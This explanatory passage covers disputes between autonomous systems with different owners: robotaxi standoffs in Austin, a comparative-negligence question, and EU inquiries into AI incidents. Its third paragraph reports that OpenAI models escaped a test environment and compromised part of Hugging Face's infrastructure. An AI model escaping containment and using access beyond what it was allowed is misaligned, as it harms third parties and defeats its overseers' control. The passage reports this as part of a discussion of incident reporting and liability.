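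Robotaxis with different owners have so far blocked each other's way. In October 2026, a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a car from Amazon's Zoox met in Austin, Texas. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) calls this the first filmed standoff between three robotaxis. According to a Chinese news report, *无人驾驶名场面* (凤凰网, 2026), the street was narrow, with parked cars on both sides, and the three companies' cars had no way to communicate or agree on who should go first. The person who filmed them said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly reversed to make room.

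In November, a Waymo in Austin turned into the wrong lane and left a Tesla Cybercab stuck between two Waymos (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*). If the Cybercab had damaged a parked car while trying to get out, Tesla could have argued that Waymo was partly at fault. Under comparative negligence, a court would have had to weigh the Waymo's wrong turn against how the Cybercab reversed.

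The EU has also inquired about harm by AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office. They argue that the Act required reporting this incident but might not cover future ones.

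*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The agents that caused the harm in the Hugging Face incident all belonged to OpenAI, so the inquiry does not have to divide responsibility for it between different owners.
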